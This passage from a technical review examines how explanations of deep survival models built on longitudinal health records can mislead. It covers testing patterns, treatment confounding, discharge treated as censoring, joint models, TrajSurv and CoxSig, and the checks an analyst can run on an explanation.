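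That doesn't mean the full model got over half of its accuracy from counting tests, because the values may carry much of the same information. When Lübberstedt and colleagues swapped the blood tests' input channels, so that the network might receive sodium values as creatinine, the AUROC fell to 0.57, although the number of tests had not changed. They conclude that the network depends on the values, which is probably true, but the swapped records don't resemble any real patient's and could also lower the AUROC of a network that relied on both the values and the number of tests.

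Developers can check how much a survival model relies on testing patterns by retraining it without masks and time gaps and comparing the two versions. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 31,692 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours. The network with masks and gaps ranked patients better than the one without them.

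Some developers leave these inputs out, hoping the model will work better in hospitals with other testing habits. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this idea on weekend admissions, when patients who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar patients admitted on weekdays. They trained each network once on weekday patients and once on weekend patients, tested both versions on weekend patients, and compared the C-indices. The average difference was 0.016 for the network without masks and gaps and 0.011 for the network with them. They conclude that ignoring testing patterns makes models transfer less well. The standard deviations were 0.012 and 0.009, so it is safer to conclude only that leaving out masks and gaps didn't help. Moving a model from weekdays to weekends within one hospital is also a milder test than moving it to another country.

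Some traces of testing remain even without the mask. The network without masks still took one step for each round of tests, so it could count the rounds, and a value carried forward unchanged suggests that nobody repeated the test. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a plainer case in data on pneumonia patients, where a urea value of 0 meant that nobody had measured it or that somebody had assumed it was normal. The model learned that 0 meant low risk, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked well. A reader of the model's urea curve could wrongly conclude that having no urea in the blood is healthy.

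It is therefore better to keep the mask and explain it separately from the value. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient without a creatinine test, 16% if the record contains a test with an average result, and 14% with the patient's real, normal result. Having the test ordered adds 6 percentage points, and the normal result subtracts 2. A single bar for creatinine would show +4, which would suggest to a doctor that the normal result raised the patient's risk.

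Masks and time gaps also reflect different decisions. A gap depends on when the patient came, and a mask on what the doctor ordered at that visit. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) models the two separately for repeated measurements, and lists an extension to survival outcomes as future work. Jeanselme and colleagues predict survival along with when the next tests will happen and which ones they will be. But their network computes all three predictions from one shared internal state, so an attribution of predicted survival can still mix the effects of illness and testing.

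### Treatments that hide danger or mark it

In the mid-1990s, a project trained several kinds of model on pneumonia patients to help decide who could safely be treated at home. One model, which learned if-then rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this the networks had learned.

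Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom had died. It adds up one curve for each covariate and ten terms for pairs of covariates, so anyone can see exactly how it reaches a prediction. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. No attribution method could have prevented this mistake, since the explanation was already exact. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana accepts that asthmatics have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". The model's prediction was right for patients who would get that care, but it would be dangerous to withhold the care because of it.

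In a readable model, an expert can delete the asthma term or reverse its sign. Deleting asthma from a neural network's inputs is less reliable because wheezing and chronic lung disease can partly serve as proxies for it. None of the 46 covariates recorded intensive care, but including it might not have solved the problem. If asthmatics were admitted to intensive care as a precaution and other patients only when they were already very ill, asthma would still look protective among intensive care patients.

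Treatment can also look harmful because the sickest patients receive it. In Lee and colleagues' cystic fibrosis ranking, days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital raised the predicted risk of respiratory death by 3.2 percentage points, probably because doctors use these drugs for severe infections. Days of intravenous antibiotics at home raised it by only 1.4 points, which supports this explanation. If the drugs themselves caused the harm, the two effects should be similar, although the ranges of days may differ. Continuous oxygen therapy likewise raised the predicted risk by 1.5 points, but this is not a reason for these patients to stop it.

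Factors that lower the predicted risk are no easier to interpret than those that raise it. Dornase alfa, an inhaled drug that thins mucus, lowered the predicted risk by 1.5 points. The drug may help, or doctors may prescribe it to patients who are doing better in some way that the registry doesn't record.

The same problem appears in *EnSurv* (2026), a study of kidney transplants, where dialysis in the first week after the operation was among the strongest markers of shorter predicted graft survival. Patients need this early dialysis because the new kidney isn't yet working properly, so withholding it would lengthen the predicted survival but harm the patient.

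To investigate such a result, an analyst can line up patients by the date treatment started and look at their measurements and predicted risks before and after. If lung function and weight were already falling before the first course of antibiotics, the analyst should then find patients with the same earlier decline who did not start treatment. If the predicted risk jumps only in treated patients, the network is responding to the treatment record itself. This still doesn't show whether the treatment helped or harmed, because doctors may have seen something that the record lacks. The comparison also needs frequent data, because in a registry with roughly yearly visits, an infection and its treatment can first appear in the same entry.

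### Patients who go home

DySurv counts discharge as censoring when it models death in hospital, and Zeng and colleagues also give discharge as an example of censoring. The time of discharge carries information about the risk of death, even if the record is complete. Whether a patient goes home on day 6 depends on how days 3 to 5 went, and a model that predicts on day 2 has no data from those days.

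The patients who remain are therefore sicker than those who leave, which affects even simple averages. *International Changes in COVID-19 Clinical Trajectories Across 315 Hospitals and 6 Countries* warns against comparing mean laboratory values from early and late hospital days within one wave of the pandemic, because discharge, transfer and death had changed which patients were still in hospital to be tested.

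An invented example shows what this does to a survival model. Two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, and in each group five die in the first week and five in the second. The groups differ only in whether patients have help at home. Those with help can leave as soon as they are stable, while those who live alone have to stay another week. Everyone who goes home survives.

| | Help at home | Lives alone |
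|---|---|---|
| Deaths in week 1 | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Discharged after week 1 | 80 | 0 |
| Deaths in week 2 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 95 |
| **True two-week risk of death** | 10% | 10% |
| **Predicted, discharge as censoring** | 37% | 10% |
| **Predicted, discharge as a competing event** | 10% | 10% |

Treating discharge as censoring amounts to assuming that the 80 patients who went home would have died at the same rate as the 15 who were too ill to leave. The predicted survival for the group with help at home is then 0.95 × 10/15, or 63%. A faithful attribution that compares the two groups therefore shows help at home adding 27 percentage points to the predicted risk of death, although it has no effect on anyone's survival. At one week, the predicted risk is 5% for both groups, which is correct, so a chart of attributions by horizon would start at zero and then climb. Readers could easily mistake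 this for a harmful effect that develops late.

The same error can affect real signs of recovery. Falling creatinine is a good sign, and it also helps patients get home. Patients whose creatinine fell but who are still in hospital two weeks later probably have some other serious problem. The network learns a high late hazard from them, so the explanation understates how good a sign the fall was and could even show it as a bad one.

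Analysts can address this by varying the censoring rule and seeing which explanations change. Dynamic-DeepHit accepts competing events, so an analyst can enter discharge as a second type of event and retrain the network. If help at home then drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, its importance came from the censoring. Training a model to predict discharge also helps, because any covariate that strongly predicts going home is suspect in the model of death.

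Treating discharge as a competing event, however, changes the predicted outcome to death in hospital, so a patient who goes home to die counts as discharged. Anything that speeds up discharge can lower this risk without saving a life. If the hospital can link its records to a death register, the analyst can instead predict death within 30 days, in or out of hospital, and discharge no longer ends the follow-up.

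### Why a what-if curve does not predict the effect of treatment

Suppose a model's predicted risk of death is 30% at a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL and 10% at 1.0, with the rest of the record unchanged. Lowering a patient's creatinine would not necessarily lower their actual risk, because creatinine is mainly a sign of kidney failure and not the cause of the harm. Creatinine can fall because the kidneys recover, because dialysis removes it, or because intravenous fluid dilutes the blood. The patient's chances could be very different in these three cases, but the model makes the same prediction if only the creatinine value changes in the record.

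The difference between the two readings can be written down. Let $C$ be creatinine and $Z$ the rest of the record. For a model that predicts perfectly, the partial dependence curve is the left side of

$$\mathbb E_Z\big[P(T\le t\mid C=c,\,Z)\big]\;\overset{?}{=}\;P\big(T\le t\mid \mathrm{do}(C=c)\big),$$

and the right side is the risk if somebody intervened to set creatinine to $c$. Better predictions don't make the two sides equal. That takes assumptions about patients and their care.

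"Setting creatinine to $c$" has to mean a specific intervention, such as starting dialysis today. An analyst studying the effect of dialysis should therefore make dialysis the exposure rather than edit a laboratory value. $Z$ must then include everything that influenced both the decision to start dialysis and the patient's survival. In the pneumonia data, the missing variable was the care that asthmatics received.

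$Z$ must also leave out consequences of the treatment. Dialysis lowers urea and potassium as well as creatinine, so holding urea and potassium at their old values removes part of the effect. Repeated measurements make this harder, because today's creatinine is a result of yesterday's treatment and a reason for tomorrow's. An analyst has to adjust for it when studying tomorrow's treatment but let it change when studying yesterday's, and a single what-if curve can't do both.

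The data must contain similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment. If everyone with a potassium of 7 gets dialysis, the records can't show what would have happened without it, so the network's estimate is a guess. Testing and discharge also must not depend on prognosis in ways the analysis doesn't account for.

Information about testing can help answer a causal question. *Methods for incorporating test result information within the high-dimensional propensity score framework* compares users of two kinds of acid-suppressing drugs in UK health records. It adjusts for differences between the groups using 500 automatically selected covariates. Of these, 35% recorded that a doctor had requested a test, and only 11% concerned the result. Adding the results to a version that already included the requests left the estimated hazard ratio much the same, at 1.25. The requests may already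 have captured much of what the results could add about how ill patients were. But this doesn't show that the adjustment was sufficient, because a concern about a patient that led to no test would be missing from both versions.

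## Models built so that the effect of a change can be read

Some survival models include a separate term for the change in a measurement, so a reader can see its effect directly instead of inferring it from importance scores for single test results. These models learn from the same records of care as other models, so the effect they show for rising creatinine, for example, is still only an association.

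### Separate coefficients for level and slope

Joint models offered this before deep learning did. In the usual version, the hazard depends on a biomarker's current underlying level $m(t)$, so two patients with the same level get the same hazard even if one is improving and the other is getting worse. *Combining Dynamic Predictions from Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (2013) describes an extension with a second coefficient for the slope $m'(t)$, the rate at which the level is changing:

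$$h(t)=h_0(t)\exp\{\gamma^{\top}w+\alpha_1\,m(t)+\alpha_2\,m'(t)\}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_2$ measures how the hazard differs between patients who have the same current level but different slopes. Suppose that $\alpha_2$ is 0.8 per mg/dL per day for creatinine. A patient whose creatinine has risen steadily from 1.0 to 2.0 over two days has a slope of 0.5, so the hazard is $e^{0.4}$, or 1.5, times that of a patient with a stable creatinine of 2.0. If a patient's creatinine has fallen steadily from 4.0 to 2.0 over two days, the slope is −1.0 and the hazard is 0.45 times that of the stable patient. The hazards of the rising and falling patients therefore differ by a factor of 3.3, although their current creatinine is the same.

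The size of a slope coefficient depends on the unit of time. With time in hours, the same $\alpha_2$ becomes 19.2, which implies a hazard ratio of about 218 million for a rise of 1 mg/dL per hour, faster than anyone's creatinine rises. Oppong, Rizopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Functional forms in joint models for longitudinal and time-to-event data*, recommend considering the change over a familiar period, such as 30 days, because its size is closer to what doctors see in practice.

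They fitted several versions of a joint model to data from 680 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The biomarker was the white blood cell count, with a median of ten measurements per patient, and the event was death:

| What the hazard depends on | Coefficient | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current count | 0.011 | −0.002 to 0.024 |
| Average count since the start | 0.051 | 0.015 to 0.090 |
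| Current slope | 1.402 | −1.821 to 4.751 |
| Average slope since the start | −4.355 | −13.271 to 4.443 |
| Change over the last 30 days | 1.336 | −2.051 to 4.843 |
| Acceleration (how fast the slope changes) | 1,464 | 460 to 2,486 |

The coefficients have different units, so acceleration is not a thousand times as important as the slope. Acceleration values are close to zero, and a one-unit increase would be biologically implausible. For the current slope, the hazard ratio per unit is 4.1, but the interval runs from 0.16 to 116, so we can't tell from these data whether a rising count is a good or a bad sign. A deep model trained on the same patients would have the same uncertainty, but its importance chart would probably not show it.

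The slope row comes from a version of the model that has no term for the current WBC count, so it doesn't hold the count constant. Oppong and colleagues nevertheless interpret the row as comparing patients with faster and slower rises "even if their absolute WBC levels are similar". If patients with rising counts also tend to have high counts, the slope coefficient includes part of the effect of the level. An analyst who wants the comparison in the creatinine example has to include terms for both the level and the slope, which is possible in the same software.

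Joint models need strong assumptions to be readable in this way. The analyst has to choose the shape of the trajectory, and a straight line gives each patient one slope for the whole follow-up, so it can't show a sudden recent deterioration. *Landmarking 2.0* (2021) summarises simulation studies in which joint models were fairly robust to a slightly wrong hazard formula but quite sensitive to a wrong trajectory. Slope estimates should be especially sensitive, because the slope is the derivative of the fitted curve. The analyst also has to specify the rest of the joint distribution, including the baseline hazard, as *Dynamic Prediction of Joint Longitudinal-Survival Models Using a Similarity-Based Approach* (2025) notes.

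The other limitation is the number of biomarkers these models can handle. *Retarded kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* (2021) notes that the number of parameters increases rapidly with the number of longitudinal markers. If each marker has a patient-specific starting level and slope, and all of these may be correlated, one marker needs 3 variances and covariances, five markers need 55, and fifty need 5,050. Intensive care databases contain dozens of longitudinal markers, but *Dynamic Survival Analysis with Controlled Latent States* (Bleistein, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at about five, even with recent algorithms.

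### TrajSurv

TrajSurv, the model by Zeng and colleagues, handles 53 covariates and still gives changes a visible role. It first draws a smooth curve through each patient's measurements, which yields a path $X_t$ with one coordinate for each covariate and one for time. A small network turns the values at admission into a starting latent state $z_0$. From then on, the state moves only when the path moves:

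$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z)\,\frac{dX}{dt}.$$

This is a controlled differential equation. The network $f$, which Zeng and colleagues call the vector field, outputs a matrix with one column per covariate. Each column gives the direction and distance the latent state moves when its covariate, such as creatinine, rises by one unit (here one standard deviation) and everything else stays the same. Time also has a column, so the state can drift even when every measurement is stable.

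A second network $G$ converts the last latent state into a log-risk for a Cox-type model, $h(t)=h_0(t)\exp\{G(z_{t_n})\}$, where $t_n$ is the time of the last measurement. Like DeepSurv, this model keeps hazard ratios constant over time.

Training on survival alone would leave the earlier latent states without a clear clinical meaning. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a loss that encourages the latent states of clinically similar patients to lie close together. They measure clinical distance as the difference in SOFA scores plus 20 times the difference in SOFA trends, where the trend is the hourly change over a four-hour window. Suppose patient P has a score of 8 that went from 7 to 9, a trend of +0.5. Patient Q also has a score of 8, but it went from 9 to 7. Patient R has a score of 9 that went from 8 to 10. Counting only the total score, P is 20 units from Q and 1 unit from R, so the loss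 pushes P's state closer to R's. The loss gives less weight to pairs of states that are many hours apart.

The trained states followed severity more closely than trend, which is surprising given how heavily this formula weights the trend. One possible reason is that the hourly SOFA scores reuse old test results until new ones arrive. Many trends would then be zero, and others would depend on when somebody repeated a test.

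The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 36 hours after admission. MIMIC-III supplied 20,258 admissions and eICU supplied 116,503, of which 7,958 ended in death. These are average C-indices over five runs:

| Model | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| TrajSurv | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Random survival forest | 0.784 | 0.804 |
| Recurrent Deep Survival Machines | 0.772 | 0.796 |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.768 | 0.818 |
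| SurvLatent ODE | 0.762 | 0.780 |
| Cox model with SOFA scores only | 0.754 | 0.755 |

TrajSurv's lead over Dynamic-DeepHit is fairly convincing on MIMIC-III, but on eICU it is only 0.005, about the standard deviation between runs. When Zeng and colleagues trained TrajSurv on MIMIC-III and tested it on 4,000 eICU patients, the C-index was 0.760. TrajSurv's more readable design evidently didn't make its predictions worse, but good predictions don't show that people interpret the model correctly.

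The data are also less continuous than the curves fitted to them. To save computing time, the researchers kept only hours with more than 20 measured covariates, which left an average of 4.02 time points per patient in MIMIC-III and 3.15 in eICU. Even then, more than half of the values were missing. Most of the path that drives the latent state is therefore interpolated. The interpolation method matters somewhat, since using a different one lowered the C-index on MIMIC-III from 0.803 to 0.789.

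### From movement to risk

Zeng and colleagues averaged the vector field over patients and times and ranked covariates by the length of their columns. Urea ranked highest, followed by bilirubin, white blood cell count, creatinine and haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells). The columns for creatinine and urea had a cosine similarity of 0.60, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. The two covariates therefore move the state in related directions, as one would expect of two markers of kidney function, but the directions differ too much to be called nearly identical, which is how Zeng and colleagues describe them.

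A long column shows only that a covariate moves the latent state a long way. To learn whether the movement raises or lowers the predicted risk, we also need to know how $G$ changes in that direction. The chain rule combines the two:

$$\frac{d}{dt}G(z_t)=\nabla G(z_t)\cdot f(z_t)\,\frac{dX}{dt}=\sum_k\big[\nabla G(z_t)\cdot f_k(z_t)\big]\frac{dX_k}{dt},$$

where $f_k$ is the column for covariate $k$ and $\nabla G$ is the gradient of the log-risk with respect to the latent state. The quantity in square brackets is a single signed number, the change in log-risk per unit rise in covariate $k$ for a patient in this state. Here is an invented example with two latent dimensions and $\nabla G=(1.0,\,-0.5)$:

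| Covariate | Column of $f$ | Length | Change in log-risk per unit rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematocrit | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.12 | 0 |
| Creatinine | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | +0.50 |
| Bicarbonate | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | −0.35 |

Haematocrit has the longest column but doesn't affect the risk. The ranking by length also depends on the units of the latent space. Stretching the first latent coordinate fourfold and adjusting $G$ to match leaves every prediction the same, but makes creatinine's column 2.41 long and haematocrit's 2.24. The SOFA loss restricts such stretching because it depends on distances between states, but the loss doesn't tie those distances to the risk of death.

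Adding up the contributions along a patient's path gives an exact account of how the predicted log-risk moved:

$$G(z_{t_n})-G(z_0)=\sum_k\int_0^{t_n}\nabla G(z_t)\cdot f_k(z_t)\,dX_k(t).$$

If creatinine rises by two units and bicarbonate falls by one, and the effects in the table stay constant, creatinine contributes +1.0 and bicarbonate +0.35, which together multiply the hazard by 3.9. If a patient's creatinine has been stable at 4.0 mg/dL, changes in creatinine contribute zero, as one would want, and the high level affects the hazard through the starting state. Importance scores for single measurements don't show the effect of a change in this way. Zeng and colleagues don't calculate these contributions, and they leave the analysis of individual patients' vector fields to future work.

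The calculation needs values of $G$ along the whole path, but the survival loss trains $G$ only on patients' last latent states. $G$ may therefore never have been trained on a state like the one at hour 10 of a 36-hour record. The SOFA loss helps if it places that state near the last state of a patient with a shorter record, but it also allows states from different times to lie far apart. Even if $G$ is accurate, its gradient can be unreliable. An analyst can check $G$ on earlier states by cutting the test patients' records short and comparing the model's predictions with what happened afterwards. If the predictions are poor, the developers can apply the survival loss at several cut-off times during training.

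Another limit of the equation is that the speed of a rise does not, by itself, change how far the rise moves the latent state. Zeng and colleagues present the vector field as showing the effect of feature velocities, and $dX/dt$ is a velocity, but a rise that is ten times as fast takes a tenth of the time, so it moves the state just as far. With the constant effects in the table, a one-unit rise in creatinine adds 0.50 to the log-risk whether it takes an hour or a day. The model can treat fast and slow rises differently only through the time coordinate, whose own column in the vector field moves the state for longer during a slow rise. An analyst can check whether it does so by running the same rise through the model over different periods.

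As with partial dependence, averaging the vector field can also hide effects, because columns that point in opposite directions cancel out. Zeng and colleagues warn that their average patterns may not hold for individuals.

They also find that the ranking agrees with earlier studies of intensive care. Part of that agreement comes from the training, because the SOFA score includes creatinine and bilirubin. A model that has to arrange its latent states by SOFA will move them when either changes, even if the change adds little information about survival. Urea and white blood cell count are not part of the score, so their high ranks are better evidence, though urea usually rises with creatinine. Repeating the ranking without the SOFA loss would show how much of it came from the score.

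### Four clusters of patients

Zeng and colleagues sorted the trajectories into four clusters and plotted a survival curve for each. Survival was best in the cluster whose SOFA scores started high and fell quickly, and worst in the cluster whose scores started high and stayed high. The other two clusters started with milder illness that either stayed the same or slowly improved, and their survival was in between.

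People who were severely ill and improved did better than people who were never that ill. The direction of change may explain this, but so may the reason for admission. One of the paper's two example patients had just had coronary bypass surgery and recovered neurologically within a day. Patients often wake up slowly after such an operation, which gives them a bad neurological score for a few hours. If the fast-improving cluster contains many such patients, its good survival partly reflects planned surgery. Like the SOFA studies discussed earlier, the comparison doesn't match patients on their latest score.

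The clustering method also makes speed hard to see. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses two series to find their best match, so the distance between 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 is zero, although the first rises late and the second early. The latent states may themselves contain information about timing, which would keep such patients apart, but otherwise the distance measure ignores it.

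Above all, a cluster describes an entire trajectory that summarises 53 covariates. A doctor can learn that a patient resembles others who started out severely ill and stayed that way, which could be useful. In the paper's second example, a patient whose diagnosis codes indicated sepsis moved abruptly from the region of mild, improving illness to that of persistent severe illness, and died within 300 hours. But the clusters don't show how much the risk would have changed if creatinine alone had stopped rising.

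### CoxSig and the order of events

Bleistein and colleagues use the same type of equation but let it drive the log-hazard itself:

$$\log h(t)=z(t)+\beta^{\top}W,\qquad dz(t)=\sum_k g_k(z(t))\,dX_k(t).$$

Here $z$ is a single number, and $W$ holds fixed covariates such as sex. Each $g_k$ is therefore the signed effect of a change in covariate $k$ on the log-hazard, with no second network in between. The likelihood also uses the hazard at every moment a patient is under observation, so the model is trained on the whole path, not just its end.

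The neural version, which uses a latent vector instead of one number, predicted badly. Its C-index was between 0.52 and 0.54 on three of four datasets. The researchers' preferred model, CoxSig, replaces the neural network with a regression on the path's signature, a fixed list of summaries that record how much each covariate changed and in what order. The simplest terms are the total changes since the start. The next ones combine pairs, for example

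$$\int_0^t u\,dX_k(u),$$

which weights each change by the time at which it happened. Suppose creatinine rises by 1.0 in a single step during a four-day record. The integral is 1 if the step comes on day 1 and 3 if it comes on day 3. With coefficients of 0.5 for the total change and 0.2 for this term, the early rise adds 0.7 to the log-hazard and the recent one adds 1.1. A reader can see both facts directly from the coefficients: rises are bad, and recent rises are worse.

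Sudden and gradual rises are harder to tell apart. A step of 1.0 on day 2 and a steady rise of 0.25 a day for four days give the same single and paired terms, so only terms that combine three or more changes separate them. With 50 covariates and time, including triples raises the number of terms from 2,652 to 135,303. A penalty during training shrinks the coefficients and sets many to zero, but the remaining terms still can't be read at a glance. The terms also overlap heavily, so the data may not determine each coefficient well.

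CoxSig uses only changes in a variable, so it gives the same prediction for a creatinine level that rises from 1.0 to 2.0 as for one that rises from 3.0 to 4.0. The CoxSig+ variant adds the first value as a fixed covariate. In a simulation of tumour growth, this raised the C-index from 0.696 to 0.797, although Dynamic-DeepHit reached 0.941. CoxSig did much better than Dynamic-DeepHit on data from a simulated random process (0.857 against 0.545), but that process closely matched CoxSig's assumptions. The other two datasets covered aircraft engines and the customers of a food supplier.

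CoxSig does not account for starting levels, which could also help explain why it predicted much less well than Dynamic-DeepHit and DySurv in the liver patients studied by Nguyen and Guilloux. A patient who already has a very high bilirubin at the first visit is in danger even if it never changes. CoxSig also tends to do badly when there are few longitudinal covariates, and these data had five.

### SurvLatent ODE

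*SurvLatent ODE* (Moon, Groha and Gusev, 2022) uses the latent trajectory as its forecast. A recurrent network reads the patient's record backward in time and compresses it into one starting state. A differential equation then carries this state forward through the prediction period without any new measurements, and separate networks turn it into a hazard for each type of event. The equation has no column for creatinine or any other covariate.

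Moon and colleagues used the model to predict blood clots in cancer patients, with death as a competing event. It was better than Dynamic-DeepHit at distinguishing patients who developed a clot within 47 days (AUC 0.782 against 0.729). They also grouped patients by latent state into four clusters with very different risks, then used logistic regression to find which baseline covariates predicted membership of each cluster. Pancreatic cancer and known laboratory risk factors were associated with membership of the highest-risk cluster. This is medically sensible, but because the regression used only baseline covariates, it would not show whether a later change, such as a rising platelet count, was driving the predictions.

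### Additive and self-explaining networks

Like the readable pneumonia model described earlier, a neural additive model adds up one curve for each covariate, but a small network learns each curve. Peroni, Kurban and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Neural Additive Model for Survival Analysis with EHR Data*, let each curve vary over the follow-up period:

$$\log\text{-risk}(x,t)=\sum_i f_i(x_i,t).$$

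This model is called TimeNAM. Its charts are easy to misread because they plot time since the prediction, while each covariate keeps its initial value. One version, which also includes a few pairs of covariates, was trained on check-up data from Seoul. A chart from it shows that high initial HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, contributes more to the risk of stomach cancer as the years pass. The chart doesn't show what happens if a person's HbA1c later rises.

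The Seoul model's C-index was 0.766, compared with 0.763 for both DeepSurv and an ordinary Cox model, so making it readable did not make its predictions worse. But only 248 people in the data had cancer, and one curve suggested that eating more salt is protective. An exact curve makes such a finding easy to spot but doesn't explain it. Peroni and colleagues suspect that the participants misreported their diets or that people with stomach trouble had cut down on salt.

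*CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to describing the effect of a change. Its network computes the log-risk as $f(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,x_i$, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the patient. An extra loss term pulls each weight toward the gradient of the log-risk with respect to its covariate, so the weight approximates how the prediction responds to a small increase in that covariate.

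The two requirements conflict when the response is curved. If the log-risk is $3x^2$, the weight has to be $3x$ to give the right sum, but the gradient is $6x$. At $x=2$, a reader who trusts the weight would expect an increase of 0.1 to add 0.6 to the log-risk, but it adds about 1.2. The weights can match the gradient everywhere only if doubling all the covariates doubles the log-risk. An analyst who wants the gradient should therefore calculate it directly, which is easy to do for any neural network.

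CoxSE also takes only fixed covariates, so a "change" in its explanations is a difference between two similar people. Either kind of model could show the effect of a change over time if its developers entered each covariate's current level and slope in place of the raw series. In an additive model, the slope curve would show how risk varies with slope among people who have the same current level, much like $\alpha_2$ in a joint model, but the effect would not have to be linear.

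Such a model would probably need a term for level and slope together, since a rise may matter more in someone whose kidneys are already failing. In simulations with 50,000 people, Alabdallah and colleagues found that a purely additive network, which leaves out interactions, predicted less well than CoxSE, with a C-index of 0.708 compared with 0.779. On simpler data without interactions, the additive network predicted as well as the other models but still ranked three covariates in the wrong order. Its curves represented the network exactly, so the error was in how the network had divided the risk among the covariates.

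The review by Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues describes additive designs, including a network that accepts covariates that change over time and can account for repeated measurements of the same person. *ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) presents an additive model that predicts about as well as existing survival models.

### Work from 2026

Newer research has mostly taken other approaches. A 2026 dissertation at the University of Washington, *Towards Trustworthy Modeling of Patient Trajectory with Longitudinal Electronic Health Records*, includes a model that learns continuous latent trajectories and explains them in two steps, as TrajSurv does. Its later chapters cover teams of language-model agents that read patient records to detect cancer early. ATLAS, by Nissen and colleagues, samples a patient's possible futures. A doctor could use these samples to see what tends to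 follow a rise in creatinine, but ATLAS gives no coefficient for the rise.

An analyst can read CoxSig's simpler coefficients as effects of changes and of their timing, at least with a handful of covariates. Nguyen and Guilloux argued in November 2026 that reliance on latent representations prevents researchers from directly attributing predictions to clinical measurements at particular times, which seems too pessimistic for CoxSig in such cases. The chain rule offers a similar reading of TrajSurv, but someone would first have to show that its risk estimates are reliable at earlier points in a patient's stay.

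## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Any explanation of a deep survival model needs testing, whatever method produced it. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because an explanation that fails one isn't worth testing further until the developers know why.

### Accuracy and calibration

If a model can't predict the outcome, we can't learn anything about patients by explaining it. Magnuszewski and Kretowska (2025), in *Finding differences between discrete-time deep learning survival models*, trained five survival networks on each of three public datasets with fixed covariates. On SUPPORT, a dataset of 8,873 hospital patients, the networks' average C-indices were between 0.45 and 0.50, so none did better than chance. Magnuszewski and Kretowska still interpreted the Shapley values and suggested that patients who breathe faster might survive slightly longer.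 Three of the networks averaged about 0.45, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across 200 random splits of the data. Chance alone is unlikely to produce scores below 0.5 that consistently, so there may have been a mistake in the training or scoring.

Before relying on an explanation, the analyst should check how well the model predicts at the prediction time and horizon that the explanation refers to. The model fails this check if its C-index is close to 0.5 or its predicted risks are far from the observed ones. The analyst should also fit a Cox model to the latest measurements. If the Cox model predicts just as well, the hospital can use it instead and read its coefficients.

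The Brier score formula printed in Nguyen and Guilloux has no weights for censoring, so patients lost to follow-up before the horizon add nothing to the sum but still count in the denominator. If 40 of 100 patients are lost this way, a model that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone scores 0.15 instead of the usual 0.25, which makes it look much better than it is.

### A random explanation

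The next step is to compare the explanation with random ones. For each of, say, 200 patients, the analyst shuffles the attributions among the inputs 100 times. For the real explanation and each shuffled version, the analyst then removes the five inputs with the largest attributions in absolute value and records how much the prediction changes. The explanation fails if its average change is no larger than that of most shuffled versions. In the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, several published methods sometimes failed this kind of comparison.

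Beating a random explanation can be too easy a test in health records. If 90% of the cells in a record are empty, a random explanation mostly highlights filler values, and almost any method will do better. Shuffling the attributions only among measured values gives a fairer comparison.

A covariate unrelated to the outcome is another useful control. In their analysis of breast cancer patients, Nguyen and Guilloux included smoking history as an uninformative covariate to test whether the explanations would assign it importance. But the event was death, and smoking also causes fatal heart and lung disease, so smoking history could help a model predict it. A column of random numbers is a safer control. If a laboratory test gets no more importance than the random column, the analyst can't distinguish its influence from noise.

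### New seeds and new splits

Two training runs of the same network can reach the same accuracy in different ways. To see how much this affects the explanation, an analyst can:

1. explain one trained network twice, which shows how much the explanation method varies by itself;
2. retrain the network ten times on the same data from different random starts;
3. retrain it ten more times on different random splits of the data.

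The analyst should explain the same patients with the same replacement values in each run. The explanation fails if a covariate's effect changes sign between runs, or if its rank moves so much that the published order is arbitrary. Sometimes only part of the explanation fails. Suppose creatinine gets 20% of the importance and urea 5% in one run, and 6% and 19% in another. Their order is meaningless, but their combined share is stable at 25%, so the analyst can report them together as one bar labelled "kidney function".

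Magnuszewski and Kretowska trained each type of network 200 times on different splits of the data. In METABRIC, a dataset of 1,904 breast cancer patients, the C-index of each type had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.06 between runs. The best and worst types differed by only 0.08 on average, so a single split could easily have put them in the wrong order. Their charts show attributions averaged over all 200 runs, which is sensible for comparing types of network. But a hospital uses one trained network, and the average doesn't show how far that network's attributions may be from those of the others.

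### Models of equal accuracy

Nguyen and Guilloux's breast cancer data show what can happen when an analyst explains several models of the same patients. The data come from MSK-CHORD, a database from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and cover 3,253 patients with about 20 measurement times each. The repeated measurements were two tumour markers in the blood, CEA and CA 15-3. Age, cancer stage, two receptor types and smoking history were fixed covariates. Three models predicted survival about equally well, though only moderately, and DynSurvX explained their predictions for 200 patients:

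| Model | Most important covariates | Most important period |
|---|---|---|
| CoxSig | Both tumour markers, then age | Early and recent measurements |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | Almost only the two tumour markers | Recent measurements |
| DySurv | CEA, with less for CA 15-3 and the rest spread over fixed covariates | About the same throughout |

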